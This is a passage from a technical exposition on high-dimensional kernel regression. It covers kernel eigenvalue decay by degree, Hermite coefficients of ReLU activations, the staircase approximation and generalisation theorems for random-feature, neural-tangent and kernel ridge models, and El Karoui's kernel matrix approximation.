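The total weights in the table add up to 2.67, and all higher degrees together contribute the remaining 0.05 of h(1) = 2.72. From one degree to the next, the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 100, then 102, then 104. A linear function with mean square one has a squared kernel norm of about 100, while a cubic harmonic with the same mean square has a squared norm of about a million.

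The wide gaps between the eigenvalues of successive degrees are a feature of high dimension. On a circle, where d = 2, each degree k above zero has only two functions, cos kθ and sin kθ, and *Spectral Landmarks* (2026) expresses the eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel in terms of Bessel functions. For the kernel e^t, the eigenvalues for degrees 0 to 3 are 1.266, 0.565, 0.136 and 0.022, which fall by successive factors of about 2.2, 4.2 and 6.1.

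The width of the kernel determines how its weight is spread over the degrees. A Gaussian kernel with σ² = d/α is proportional to e^(αt), so c_k = α^k/k!. Divided by their sum, these coefficients are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean α. At α = 1, degrees 0 to 2 carry 92% of the weight, but at α = 4, where the kernel is half as wide, they carry 24%.

The approximation ξ_k ≈ h^(k)(0)/d^k holds for each fixed k as d grows, but a proof about kernel regression has to control infinitely many degrees at once. The total weights ξ_k B(d,k) are non-negative and add up to h(1), so ξ_k is at most h(1)/B(d,k). Since B(d,k) grows with k, every eigenvalue above degree ℓ is at most of order d^(-ℓ-1). In *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma that if h is a fixed smooth function whose power series has only positive coefficients,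 every eigenvalue above degree ℓ is smaller than ξ_ℓ by at least a factor of order d, once d is large enough.

Theories for fixed dimension instead describe the same kernels by a power law. On the sphere, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, listed in decreasing order, eventually decay as j^(-d/(d−1)), which at d = 100 is j^(-1.01). Barzilai and Shamir (2023) point out in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* that this law sets in only at indices j far beyond polynomial size in d. Data sets of realistic size never reach those indices. In the e^t example, eigenvalues 102 to 5,150 are all equal and the next is about a hundred times smaller, so a smooth power law fits neither the flat stretch nor the drop.

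### Hermite coefficients of the activation

For the RF kernel, the activation function σ determines the weights c_k. As d grows, √d·t approaches a standard Gaussian variable G, and the Gegenbauer polynomials, suitably rescaled, approach the Hermite polynomials He_k. These are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, with E[He_k(G)²] = k!, and the first four are 1, u, u² − 1 and u³ − 3u. At d = 100, the degree-3 part of x_1³ is x_1³ − 2.94x_1, which is already close to u³ − 3u.

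The k-th Hermite coefficient of the activation is μ_k = E[σ(G)He_k(G)], and σ is the sum of the terms (μ_k/k!)·He_k. If u and v are standard Gaussians with covariance t, then E[He_j(u)He_k(v)] is k!·t^k when j = k and zero otherwise. Inserting the expansion of σ into the definition of the RF kernel gives

h_RF(t) = Σ_k (μ_k²/k!) t^k,

so c_k = μ_k²/k!. The corresponding weight of the NT kernel is exactly k times as large, because E[σ'(G)He_(k−1)(G)] = μ_k. The two kernels therefore lack the same degrees, except that the NT kernel also gives no weight to constants in the limit.

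Misiakiewicz and Montanari call a kernel generic if c_k > 0 for every k, and warn that KRR otherwise never fits the degrees where c_k = 0. For the RF model, Ghorbani and colleagues require μ_k ≠ 0 only up to the degree in question. Polynomial activations cannot have nonzero coefficients at every degree. With σ(u) = u², for instance, every neuron is a quadratic, so no linear combination of neurons has a degree-3 part.

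A degree is missing from a kernel's function space only if its eigenvalue is zero, and that eigenvalue can be positive even when the degree's power series coefficient is zero. For example, the kernel h(t) = t³ has c_1 = 0, but its degree-1 eigenvalue is E[t⁴] = 3/(d(d+2)). Its function space therefore contains linear functions, although their eigenvalue is the size expected at degree 2.

### The degrees that ReLU misses

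For the ReLU, the eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 on are exactly zero, because each neuron is the sum of a linear function and an even function, and even functions are orthogonal to every odd harmonic. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) notes that even infinitely many such neurons cannot represent these degrees. The targets in its experiments therefore contain no odd degrees.

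The defect is visible in the predictions of any RF model with plain ReLU neurons, because f̂(x) − f̂(−x) is always a linear function of x. Suppose that the true function is x_1x_2x_3, which changes sign when x does. If the model fits the label y at a training input x, then apart from a linear term it also predicts y at −x, where the right answer is −y. Its excess error is at least E[(x_1x_2x_3)²], which is 0.94 at d = 100, no matter how many examples and neurons it has.

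Training the first layer does not help, because a sum of ReLU neurons without bias terms (constants added inside each neuron) is a linear function plus an even one, whatever the weights. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) proves this for two-layer networks. Such a network can still fit the training points perfectly using even degrees alone, but it then generalises poorly. With bias terms, the low odd degrees appeared among the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix.

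An experiment in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) shows a related effect outside the spherical setting. Two products, x_3x_4x_5 and x_0x_3x_4x_5, explained the training data equally well. An RF model with the activation (1 + u)⁶ learned the lower-degree product, x_3x_4x_5, while one with ReLU neurons gave both products the same coefficient.

A shift repairs the ReLU. For σ(u) = max(u − u_0, 0) the second derivative is a spike at u_0, so two integrations by parts give, for k ≥ 2,

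μ_k = φ(u_0) He_(k−2)(u_0),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. At u_0 = 0 every odd Hermite polynomial vanishes, which brings back the missing degrees of the plain ReLU. At u_0 = 0.5, the shift that Ghorbani and colleagues use in their simulations, the weights are:

| Degree k | c_k, plain ReLU | c_k, shift 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1592 | 0.0391 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0952 |
| 2 | 0.0796 | 0.0620 |
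| 3 | 0 | 0.0052 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 0.0029 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0020 |

Almost every shift, not just 0.5, gives a positive weight to every degree. A shift fails only if it is a root of some Hermite polynomial, and each of these polynomials has finitely many roots. For example, the shift u_0 = 1 fails because He_2(1) = 0, which makes c_4 zero.

Large shifts have a different drawback. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) gives the coefficients for degrees 0 and 1 and observes that a ReLU's correlation with low-degree Hermite polynomials shrinks as the shift becomes large. At u_0 = 0.5, degrees 0 to 2 still carry 94% of the total weight h(1). At u_0 = 3 they carry about 6%, since a neuron that is active for only one input in 740 is poorly suited to representing smooth functions.

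## What a finite number of random neurons can represent

With the shifted ReLU, the RF kernel gives positive weight to every degree, so infinitely many random neurons can approximate any f with finite E[f(x)²]. A finite number cannot. To isolate the effect of width, suppose that the data are unlimited. Least squares then finds the best possible output weights, and the only error left is the approximation error

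R_RF(f) = min over a of E[(f(x) − Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩))²].

The random weights w_i stay fixed, so this error depends on them. The definition of the NT error R_NT(f) replaces the sum with Σ_i ⟨a_i, x⟩σ'(⟨w_i, x⟩), where each a_i is now a vector in ℝ^d.

### The theorems for RF and NT

Ghorbani and colleagues determined both errors in a 2019 preprint, which the *Annals of Statistics* published in 2021. The inputs and the weights w_i are uniform on their spheres, as before. Let ℓ be a positive whole number and δ any fixed positive number. If N lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), then with probability tending to one as d grows,

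R_RF(f) ≈ E[(P>ℓ f)²] and R_NT(f) ≈ E[(P>ℓ+1 f)²],

where the discrepancy is a vanishing fraction of E[f²]. The RF model therefore fits the best polynomial of degree ℓ and nothing more, and the NT model with the same neurons gets one degree further.

The cubic x_1³ illustrates both results. At d = 100, its linear part accounts for 61% of its second moment. If N is between d and d², both models should fit the linear part and leave an error of 39%. If N is between d² and d³, NT should fit the whole cubic. RF can also fit quadratics in this range, but x_1³ has no degree-2 part, so RF's error stays at 39%.

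The two halves of each theorem need different assumptions. The claim that RF cannot fit the higher degrees requires only that E[σ²] is finite, and σ may even change with d. The claim that RF fits the lower degrees requires nonzero Hermite coefficients μ_0, …, μ_ℓ, and NT needs them up to μ_(ℓ+1). The plain ReLU therefore fails this condition once it includes μ_3. The claim that NT cannot fit the higher degrees also assumes that σ' does not grow too fast and that two of its high Hermite coefficients satisfy a technical inequality, which Ghorbani and colleagues find to hold for all common activations.

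The theorems leave out values of N close to an integer power of d, where the error drops from one level to the next. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) fills this gap for RF by computing the error when N is a constant multiple of any positive power of d. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) extends the RF theorem to other feature maps and data distributions, and *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) gives a version for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

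### Pointwise and worst-case bounds

Both theorems are pointwise, meaning that they give the error for each target f separately, with f fixed before the random weights are drawn. They would be false if f could depend on the weights, because f(x) = σ(⟨w_1, x⟩) is one of the features and has error zero.

Older theorems bound the error for the hardest function in a class. V. E. Maiorov proved in 1999 that if the class limits the size of r derivatives, the worst error of a two-layer network with N neurons lies between C_1(d)·N^(-r/(d−1)) and C_2(d)·N^(-r/(d−1)). The result applies to full networks, whose weights can all adapt to the target. With d = 100, r = 2 and a million neurons, N^(-r/(d−1)) is 0.76, and the theorem does not specify the constants.

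Andrew Barron's 1993 bound covers functions whose Fourier transform has little weight at high frequencies. Its proof samples neurons from a distribution that depends on the target, which the RF model does not allow. In 2017, Francis Bach gave explicit upper and lower bounds for the RF model, but his lower bounds concern the worst function in a kernel's function space.

Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, come closest to a worst-case counterpart of the RF theorem. They study random ReLU neurons with bias terms and inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. They ask how many neurons bring the root-mean-square error below ε for every function that changes by at most L times the distance moved. For a fixed ratio L/ε and large d, the required number is d raised to a power proportional to (L/ε)², so halving the allowed error roughly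 quadruples the exponent. Their upper and lower bounds agree only up to a constant factor in that exponent, which is too coarse to distinguish d² from d³, as the pointwise theorems can.

A worst-case lower bound also does not rule out that the model does well on the function at hand. Proving from worst-case bounds alone that trained networks beat their linearisations would require showing that gradient descent succeeds on every function in the class, which Ghorbani and colleagues considered out of reach.

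### Why the higher degrees are out of reach

For given weights, the best fit has a closed form. Let v_i = E[f(x)σ(⟨w_i, x⟩)] be the overlap of f with neuron i, and let U be the N × N matrix of overlaps between neurons, U_ij = E[σ(⟨w_i, x⟩)σ(⟨w_j, x⟩)]. The error of the coefficients a is

E[f²] − 2⟨a, v⟩ + ⟨a, Ua⟩.

Its minimum is at a = U^(-1)v, which gives

R_RF(f) = E[f²] − ⟨v, U^(-1)v⟩.

The last term is the part of f that the neurons capture. The proof has to show that it is negligible when f contains only degrees above ℓ.

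The overlaps v_i are small. Averaged over the random weights, v_i² equals Σ_{k>ℓ} ξ_k E[f_k²], where the ξ_k are the eigenvalues of the RF kernel. These eigenvalues are at most of order d^(-ℓ-1), so v_i² is typically at most of that order too.

Small overlaps could still add up to something useful if the neurons were nearly copies of one another, because U^(-1) would then be huge. They are not. Splitting the neurons by degree gives

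U_ij = Σ_k ξ_k B(d,k) Q_k(⟨w_i, w_j⟩),

where the Q_k are the Gegenbauer polynomials. On the diagonal Q_k = 1, while for two different neurons Q_k is typically about 1/√B(d,k). If N is much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), the degrees above ℓ therefore contribute almost exactly s·I to U, where s = Σ_k ξ_k B(d,k) over k > ℓ. The lower degrees can only increase the eigenvalues of U, so none of them is much below s. The captured part is then at most about

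|v|²/s ≤ N · (max ξ_k) · E[f²] / Σ_k ξ_k B(d,k) ≤ (N/B(d,ℓ+1)) · E[f²].

The last step uses that ξ_k B(d,k) is one term of the sum and that B(d,k) grows with k. Since B(d,ℓ+1) is of order d^(ℓ+1), the fraction N/B(d,ℓ+1) tends to zero.

Most of the proof shows that the high-degree part of U is close to a multiple of the identity. For a single degree k, the squared off-diagonal entries of Q_k sum to about N²/B(d,k). This is small only when N is well below d^(k/2), which covers degrees 2ℓ + 3 and above but not ℓ + 1 to 2ℓ + 2. For those degrees, Ghorbani and colleagues bound a high power of the matrix by summing products of its entries along closed walks from neuron to neuron. Averaging over the position of a neuron that a walk visits only once produces a factor 1/B(d,k), which is enough to show that the matrix tends to the identity whenever N ≤ d^(k−δ).

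A symmetry argument reaches the same bound in fewer steps. The best fit is the orthogonal projection of f onto the space that the N neurons span. The random weights have the same distribution in every direction, so averaging this projection over them gives a dot-product kernel, which has one eigenvalue for each degree. The degree-k eigenvalue is the expected share of a degree-k function that the neurons capture. The eigenvalues of a projection onto N dimensions add up to N, and averaging preserves this sum. The degree-k eigenvalue occurs B(d,k) times, so the expected share is at most N/B(d,k). Hsu and colleagues also combine dimension counting with symmetry to find an explicit function that is hard for random ReLUs to approximate on the cube.

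This bound holds at every finite d and for any activation. At d = 100, one hundred random neurons capture on average at most 100/5,049, or 2%, of a quadratic harmonic. A thousand neurons (d^1.5) could capture up to 20%, so the steps of the limit theorem are not yet sharp at this dimension.

### Why the lower degrees are within reach

The proof of the other half of the RF theorem uses an explicit choice of output weights. For f of degree at most ℓ, we want a function α such that the average of α(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩) over all random weights w equals f(x) exactly. This averaging multiplies the degree-k part of α by a constant whose square is ξ_k, so we get α by dividing each degree-k part f_k of f by its constant and summing. The mean square of α is Σ_k E[f_k²]/ξ_k, which is the squared kernel norm ‖f‖_K².

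Now draw N weights and set a_i = α(w_i)/N. The model's output is a sample average whose expected value is f(x), and its variance falls like 1/N. Averaged over the weights, the error is at most

h_RF(1) · ‖f‖_K² / N.

The best coefficients give an error no larger than this. Since 1/ξ_k is of order d^k, the bound is of order d^ℓ/N, which vanishes once N is much larger than d^ℓ.

For the ReLU with shift 0.5 at d = 100, the bound is about 220/N for a linear target with mean square one and about 17,000/N for a quadratic harmonic, so a million neurons leave at most 2% of the quadratic unrepresented. A hundred neurons leave at least 98% of it unrepresented on average.

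### RF and NT at equal parameter count

The exponents in both theorems match a count of parameters. The polynomials of degree at most ℓ form a space of about d^ℓ/ℓ! dimensions. A linear model with p parameters spans at most p dimensions, so it needs at least that many parameters to contain this space. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore plot the error against log p/log d, with p = N for RF and p = Nd for NT. Both models follow the same staircase, with a drop near each whole number. At d = 100, an NT model with 1,000 neurons should be on the same step as an RF model with 100,000 neurons, since both have 10^5 parameters.

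Counting alone proves only that p must be large. The upper bound shows that random neurons use their dimensions well. Counting also does not rule out that a small model fits a particular high-degree function, since even a one-parameter model can fit a function that happens to be its feature. The symmetry argument excludes this for random features, because a random space is no better suited to one function of a given degree than to another. Ghorbani and colleagues compare random features with an ordinary expansion in monomials. If the expansion keeps far fewer than d^(ℓ+1) monomials, its error on a typical function, meaning a fixed function after a random rotation, is again E[(P>ℓ f)²].

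For NT, the symmetry argument works without change. The features span at most Nd dimensions, so the expected share of a degree-k function that they capture is at most Nd/B(d,k). The original proof uses the same approach as the RF proof and is much longer. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain, RF features are independent given the input, whereas each neuron supplies d NT features that all depend on the same w_i. The matrix U then consists of d × d blocks. Each diagonal block has one eigenvalue in the direction of w_i and another for the perpendicular directions. The technical condition on two Hermite coefficients ensures that both stay away from zero, as the proof requires.

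Both models need about Nd operations to compute a prediction, which is about p for NT but pd for RF. In the example with 10^5 parameters, NT therefore needs about a hundredth as many operations as RF. However, Ghorbani and colleagues mention a special case, from separate work of theirs, in which RF is somewhat more accurate.

### The simulations

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the predictions with the ReLU shifted by 0.5 and two noise-free targets, a quadratic and a cubic:

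f_2(x) = (x_1² + … + x_(d/2)²) − (x_(d/2+1)² + … + x_d²),

f_3(x) = Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i).

The quadratic is a pure degree-2 harmonic. The cubic is almost purely degree 3, and its linear part makes up less than 1% of its mean square at d = 30. Each model was fitted to n examples by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when there were more parameters than examples. The error was then estimated on 1,500 fresh inputs and divided by E[f²], so a predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

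| Model | Target | d | Error relative to the trivial predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF | quadratic | 20, 30, 50, 100 | No real improvement on 1, with a slight gain at small d |
| NT | quadratic | 30, 50 | Below 1 and apparently falling to 0 as n grows |
| NT | cubic | 30, 50 | No improvement on 1 |
| Network with hand-picked neurons | cubic | 30, 50 | Far below 1 |

In the RF and NT runs, the error also peaked where the number of examples n equalled the number of parameters, which is a finite-sample effect. Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the fits using ridge regression with several penalties, with 240 neurons for d = 30 and 400 for d = 50. The penalty lowered the peak but did not change the error at large n, as one would expect if approximation error is the obstacle.

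The success of NT on the quadratic is consistent with its parameter count. At d = 30, the NT model with 240 neurons has 7,200 parameters, against 464 independent quadratic harmonics. The RF model has only 240 parameters, but the bound N/B(d,2) still allows it to capture at most 52% of a quadratic harmonic, so RF's gain at small d is unsurprising. With 8d neurons the bound shrinks like 16/d, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that the gain disappears at around d = 100.

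NT's failure on the cubic is harder to attribute to the parameter count alone. There are 4,930 independent cubic harmonics at d = 30, fewer than the model's 7,200 parameters, and 22,050 at d = 50, more than its 20,000 parameters. The failure does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees success only when N is much larger than d². At d = 30, N = 240 is well below d² = 900. The activation probably also contributes. With a shift of 0.5, degree 3 carries only about 5% of the NT kernel's total weight, and higher degrees carry about 24%, which acts like noise in the features. Simulations at d = 30 and 50 cannot separate this effect from the shortage of parameters.

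The last row of the table shows that a two-layer network can represent the cubic f_3. Each neuron depends on one randomly chosen coordinate, with weights w_i = s_i e_r(i), where e_r(i) is a coordinate direction and s_i is a standard Gaussian number. Only the output weights were fitted. These neurons suit f_3 because it is a sum of functions of single coordinates, but choosing them requires knowing the target's form in advance. The experiment therefore gives an upper bound on the error of the best network, but does not show whether gradient descent would find such weights.

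## What a kernel method learns from a finite sample

The approximation theorems assume unlimited data and a finite number of neurons. To isolate the effect of the limited data in real problems, we can instead take the width to infinity first, so that ridge regression on the RF or NT features becomes KRR with the kernel h_RF or h_NT. We then consider n = d^κ training examples, with κ strictly between two whole numbers ℓ and ℓ + 1. Ghorbani and colleagues found that n now limits the fit as N did before. KRR fits the best polynomial of degree ℓ, the rest of f remains as error, and no other method based on a dot-product kernel does better.

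### Training points in the role of neurons

The lower bound covers much more than KRR. Consider any method that picks the function g that minimises

Σ_i L(y_i, g(x_i)) + λ‖g‖_K²

for some loss L and some dot-product kernel K. Squared loss gives KRR, and another choice of L gives the support vector machine, a standard classifier. Whatever the loss, the solution is a combination of the n functions h(⟨x, x_i⟩/d), for the same reason as in KRR. The excess error is therefore at least

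R_h(f) = min over a of E[(f(x) − Σ_i a_i h(⟨x, x_i⟩/d))²].

This minimum is a best case for the method. The coefficients can be chosen with full knowledge of f, so label noise and the choice of loss don't affect the minimum.

Let w_i = x_i/√d and σ_d(u) = h(u/√d). The vectors w_i are independent and uniform on the unit sphere, like the weights of n random neurons, and σ_d(⟨w_i, x⟩) = h(⟨x, x_i⟩/d). So R_h(f) is the approximation error of an RF model with n neurons, and the RF theorem gives a lower bound for it. The RF lower bound allows σ_d to change with d, so this completes the proof.

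The result is that if n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then with probability tending to one

R_h(f) ≈ R_h(P≤ℓ f) + E[(P>ℓ f)²],

up to a vanishing fraction of E[f²]. Both terms are non-negative, so the error cannot fall below E[(P>ℓ f)²]. The only condition on the kernel is that E[h(t)²] is finite. As in the RF theorem, f has to be fixed before anyone draws the inputs.

The symmetry argument for random neurons also applies to kernel functions, at every finite d. Averaged over random training inputs, n kernel functions capture at most a fraction n/B(d,k) of a degree-k harmonic. At d = 100, ten thousand examples therefore capture at most 6% of a cubic harmonic on average, and tuning the kernel's width or the penalty cannot raise this limit.

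Lazily trained, fully connected networks have dot-product kernels at any depth, so the bound also applies to them. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x_1³ − 3x_1, which depends on only one coordinate. No such network can beat the constant prediction zero on this function until n is close to d³. At d = 100, capturing half of its degree-3 part takes at least 85,800 examples on average.

### Ridge regression reaches the bound

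The second theorem shows that KRR attains this limit. Suppose that n is much larger than d^ℓ log d but at most d^(ℓ+1−δ). Then the excess error of KRR satisfies

E[(f(x) − f̂(x))²] ≈ E[(P>ℓ f)²],

where the discrepancy is a vanishing fraction of E[f²] + τ². This holds for every fixed penalty λ from zero up to a threshold

λ* = d^ℓ · min(ξ_0, …, ξ_ℓ),

where ξ_k is the kernel's eigenvalue for degree k. For a fixed kernel function h the threshold approaches h^(ℓ)(0), which is a constant. For h(t) = e^t it equals 1 at every ℓ. Ghorbani and colleagues state the theorem for positive λ, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari include λ = 0, the minimum-norm interpolator.

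The theorem's one condition on the kernel is that λ* must not be small compared with the total weight of the degrees above ℓ. A kernel meets this condition if h^(k)(0) > 0 for all k ≤ ℓ. The RF kernel of the plain ReLU has no degree-3 component, so it fails the condition once ℓ reaches 3.

The noise variance τ² appears only in the discrepancy. KRR at λ = 0 therefore achieves, in the limit, the lowest error possible for any dot-product kernel method on that function, even though it fits every noisy label exactly. Any constant penalty below λ*, including zero, gives the same error to leading order, whereas classical statistics would suggest that the penalty must be chosen carefully.

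The table gives the limiting error for an example target, x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, in each range of κ. The target's three terms have degrees 1, 2 and 3, and each has a mean square close to one when d is large. The last column gives the total weight of the degrees above ℓ for h(t) = e^t, which controls the effect of noise on the interpolator.

| κ between | Degrees that KRR fits | Excess error in the limit | Weight above ℓ for e^t |
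|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.72 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

Plotted against κ, the error is a staircase, flat between whole numbers. Near a whole number the theorem doesn't apply, and the error can rise to a peak before it drops. For some targets, the error doesn't drop at every whole number. For x_1³, it is the same for all κ between 1 and 3, except near 2.

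Misiakiewicz and Montanari illustrate the result with n = d^1.99, where KRR can fit only the linear part of f. This is correct in the limit, but it is accurate only when d is enormous. At d = 100, d^1.99 is about 9,550, nearly twice the number of independent quadratic harmonics. The number of examples falls below the number of quadratic harmonics only when d^0.01 exceeds 2, at d ≈ 10^30, and the bound n/B(d,2) drops below 10% only at around d = 10^130. In realistic dimensions the steps are recognisable only near their middle, for example at κ = 1.5, or 1,000 examples at d = 100.

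Ordinary least squares on all polynomials of degree at most ℓ would reach the same limiting error, since it would estimate about d^ℓ/ℓ! coefficients from many more examples than that. But the statistician would have to choose ℓ, whereas in KRR the sample size determines the degree. With the kernel and λ fixed, the degree rises by one each time n passes the next power of d.

### Splitting the kernel matrix

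The proof rests on a description of the n × n kernel matrix K. Let Y_k be the matrix with n rows and B(d,k) columns that holds the values of the degree-k harmonics at the training inputs. The expansion of the kernel by degree then gives

K = Σ_k ξ_k Y_k Y_kᵀ = K≤ℓ + K>ℓ,

where K≤ℓ collects the degrees up to ℓ and K>ℓ the rest. The two parts behave very differently.

The low-degree part has rank at most B = B(d,0) + … + B(d,ℓ), which is about d^ℓ/ℓ! and much smaller than n. The columns of the matrices Y_0, …, Y_ℓ are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two columns, divided by n, is the sample average of a product of two orthonormal functions, so as n grows it approaches one if the columns are the same and zero if they are different. To control all B² inner products at once, Ghorbani and colleagues use a concentration inequality for sums of random matrices. Each row of harmonics has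 squared length exactly B, so the inequality works once n is much larger than B log B, which is why the theorem has a factor of log d.

The nonzero eigenvalues of K≤ℓ are therefore close to nξ_0, …, nξ_ℓ, with nξ_k occurring B(d,k) times. The smallest of them is of order n/d^ℓ = d^(κ−ℓ), which grows without limit as d increases. For the kernel e^t with d = 100 and n = 1,000, one eigenvalue is near 1,000 and a hundred more are scattered around 10.

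For k > ℓ there are more harmonics than examples. As in the matrix of overlaps between random neurons, each of these degrees contributes nearly a multiple of the identity:

ξ_k Y_k Y_kᵀ = ξ_k B(d,k) · (I + Δ_k),

where Δ_k has zeros on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. If all the Δ_k are negligible, adding up the degrees gives

K>ℓ ≈ ρI, with ρ = Σ_{k>ℓ} c_k = h(1) − c_0 − … − c_ℓ,

where c_k is the coefficient of t^k in h. For h(t) = e^t at ℓ = 1, this is ρ = e − 1 − 1 ≈ 0.72. The exact weight above degree 1 at d = 100 is 0.71.

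The hard step is again to show that Δ_k is negligible. Ghorbani and colleagues reuse their closed-walk bound from the RF proof, with inputs in place of weights. A much shorter proof appeared six years later. Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, proceed as follows:

1. Replace each entry Q_k(x_i, x_j) by Q_k(x_i, x̃_j), where the points x̃_j are a fresh, independent copy of the data. (Q_k is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k, evaluated at the cosine between the two points.) A known inequality guarantees that this changes the expected size of the matrix by at most a constant factor.
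2. For fixed x_1, …, x_n, the new matrix is a sum of n independent random matrices, one for each x̃_j. Standard inequalities bound such a sum by its variance.
3. The variance involves the average of Q_k(x_i, z)Q_k(z, x_j) over a random point z, and this average is Q_k(x_i, x_j)/B(d,k). So the original matrix returns, divided by a large number.

Let s be the expected largest eigenvalue of Δ_k in absolute value, and let u = n/d^k. Up to constants and logarithms, the three steps give s ≤ √(u(s + 1)) + √u. When u is small, this implies that s is at most of order √u. Kaushik and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so the rate is optimal up to logarithms.

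At d = 100 and n = 1,000, √(n/B(d,2)) is about 0.44 for the degree-2 matrix, so K>1 is only roughly a multiple of the identity. At d = 10,000 and n = 10^6, also in the middle of the step, the ratio falls to 0.14.

### El Karoui's linear approximation

The decomposition has a precursor. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied kernel matrices when n is proportional to d and found that the problem becomes "essentially linear". In the notation used here, and in the form that Do and Vu (2012), in *The spectrum of random kernel matrices*, give, the eigenvalues of K have the same limiting distribution as those of

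[h(1) − h(0) − h'(0)]·I + h'(0)·G,

where G is the matrix with entries ⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d. The formula comes from a first-order expansion of h. Off the diagonal t is close to zero, so h(t) ≈ h(0) + h'(0)t. On the diagonal t = 1, and the multiple of the identity makes up the difference. The constant h(0) in every entry produces only one large eigenvalue, so it drops out of the limiting distribution.

For e^t, the coefficient of the identity is e − 2, the value of ρ at ℓ = 1. Ghorbani and colleagues give this coefficient as h(1) − h'(0), which is correct only when h(0) = 0 and would be 1.72 for e^t.

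El Karoui meant the result partly as a warning. Practitioners used kernel principal component analysis to find nonlinear structure in data, relying on a theory for fixed dimension in which the eigenvalues of K/n approach those of the kernel. El Karoui wrote that this theory's predictions would be badly wrong in high dimension. El Karoui also pointed out that the random vectors in such models lie close to a sphere and are almost perpendicular to one another, which may not be true of real data.

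The assumptions on h are mild. El Karoui required up to three derivatives near zero. Do and Vu required only differentiability at zero and continuity at one, for a large class of input distributions that includes the uniform distribution on the sphere.

El Karoui's theorems concern the eigenvalues of K at a single scaling of n. In a 2019 preprint, Ghorbani and colleagues extended the decomposition to every non-integer exponent κ, which brings in quadratic and higher terms. They then used it to derive the prediction error separately for each target f, and added a lower bound for all methods that use a dot-product kernel.

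Soon after the preprint, Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai bounded the error of KRR at the same scalings, n = d^κ, for targets with a bounded kernel norm. The staircase does not appear in that setting, because if ‖f‖_K² ≤ 1, the degree-k part of f has a mean square of at most ξ_k, which is of order d^(−k). KRR therefore misses very little by not learning the parts above degree ℓ, and the question is how fast the error goes to zero. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed any f with E[f²] finite, and for those targets the limiting error is usually positive.

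### A ridge penalty from the kernel itself

With the decomposition in hand, the behaviour of KRR is easy to read off. The matrix that KRR inverts is

K + λI ≈ K≤ℓ + (λ + ρ)I.

Splitting the row K(x,·) by degree in the same way gives a prediction with two terms:

f̂(x) ≈ K≤ℓ(x,·)(K≤ℓ + (λ + ρ)I)^(−1) y + K>ℓ(x,·)(K≤ℓ + (λ + ρ)I)^(−1) y.

The first term is exactly the KRR prediction for a kernel that contains only polynomials of degree at most ℓ, with penalty λ + ρ. This regression therefore has a positive ridge penalty even when λ = 0, an effect Misiakiewicz and Montanari call self-induced regularisation. A ridge penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. The high-degree part of the kernel has nearly the same effect, because it is about ρ when its two arguments are equal and close to zero for two different random inputs.

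The polynomial regression itself is an easy problem, because it has B ≈ d^ℓ/ℓ! coefficients and far more examples. In effect its labels are P≤ℓ f(x_i) plus an error P>ℓ f(x_i) + ε_i. The unlearned part of f isn't random noise, but it is orthogonal to every polynomial of degree at most ℓ, so it does about the same harm as noise of the same variance. The estimate deviates from P≤ℓ f in two ways:

- The penalty multiplies each degree-k coefficient by about nξ_k/(nξ_k + λ + ρ). Since nξ_k grows without limit and ρ does not, this factor tends to one for every k ≤ ℓ.
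- The errors in the labels add a mean square of about (B/n)·(τ² + E[(P>ℓ f)²]), which tends to zero.

The first of these explains the condition on the kernel. If ρ were much larger than λ*, it could exceed nξ_ℓ, and the kernel's own penalty would suppress the degree-ℓ part of f.

The second term of the prediction contains everything that KRR adds above degree ℓ. Its mean square is at most about

n · Σ_{k>ℓ} ξ_k² B(d,k) / (λ + ρ)²

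times the mean square of the labels. The sum is of order d^(−ℓ−1), so the bound is of order n/d^(ℓ+1) and also vanishes. In the limit f̂ therefore has nothing above degree ℓ, and its error there is the whole of E[(P>ℓ f)²].

A problem of realistic size still differs measurably from the limit. With h(t) = e^t, d = 100, n = 1,000 and λ = 0, the linear coefficients shrink by a factor of 10.05/(10.05 + 0.71) ≈ 0.93, so the fit loses about 0.4% of the linear part's mean square. Label errors have a larger effect. The polynomial regression passes on about 0.09 of their variance and the high-degree term roughly another 0.1, so interpolating pure noise of variance τ² produces an excess error of nearly 0.2τ², which is modest for a method that fits every label exactly. With κ held at 1.5, both contributions shrink like 1/√d, and at d = 10,000 they add up to about 0.02τ².

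As n grows within a step, the first error term falls and the second rises. For the kernel e^t at ℓ = 1, they are about d/n and n/d², so their sum is smallest near n = d^1.5 and grows towards both ends of the step.

### A smooth polynomial with spikes

At λ = 0 the fitted function passes through all n labels and yet is close to P≤ℓ f in mean square. Misiakiewicz and Montanari picture it as a sum f̂ = P≤ℓ f + Δ. The polynomial is smooth and does the predicting. The remainder Δ has a negligible mean square, but at each training point it takes the value

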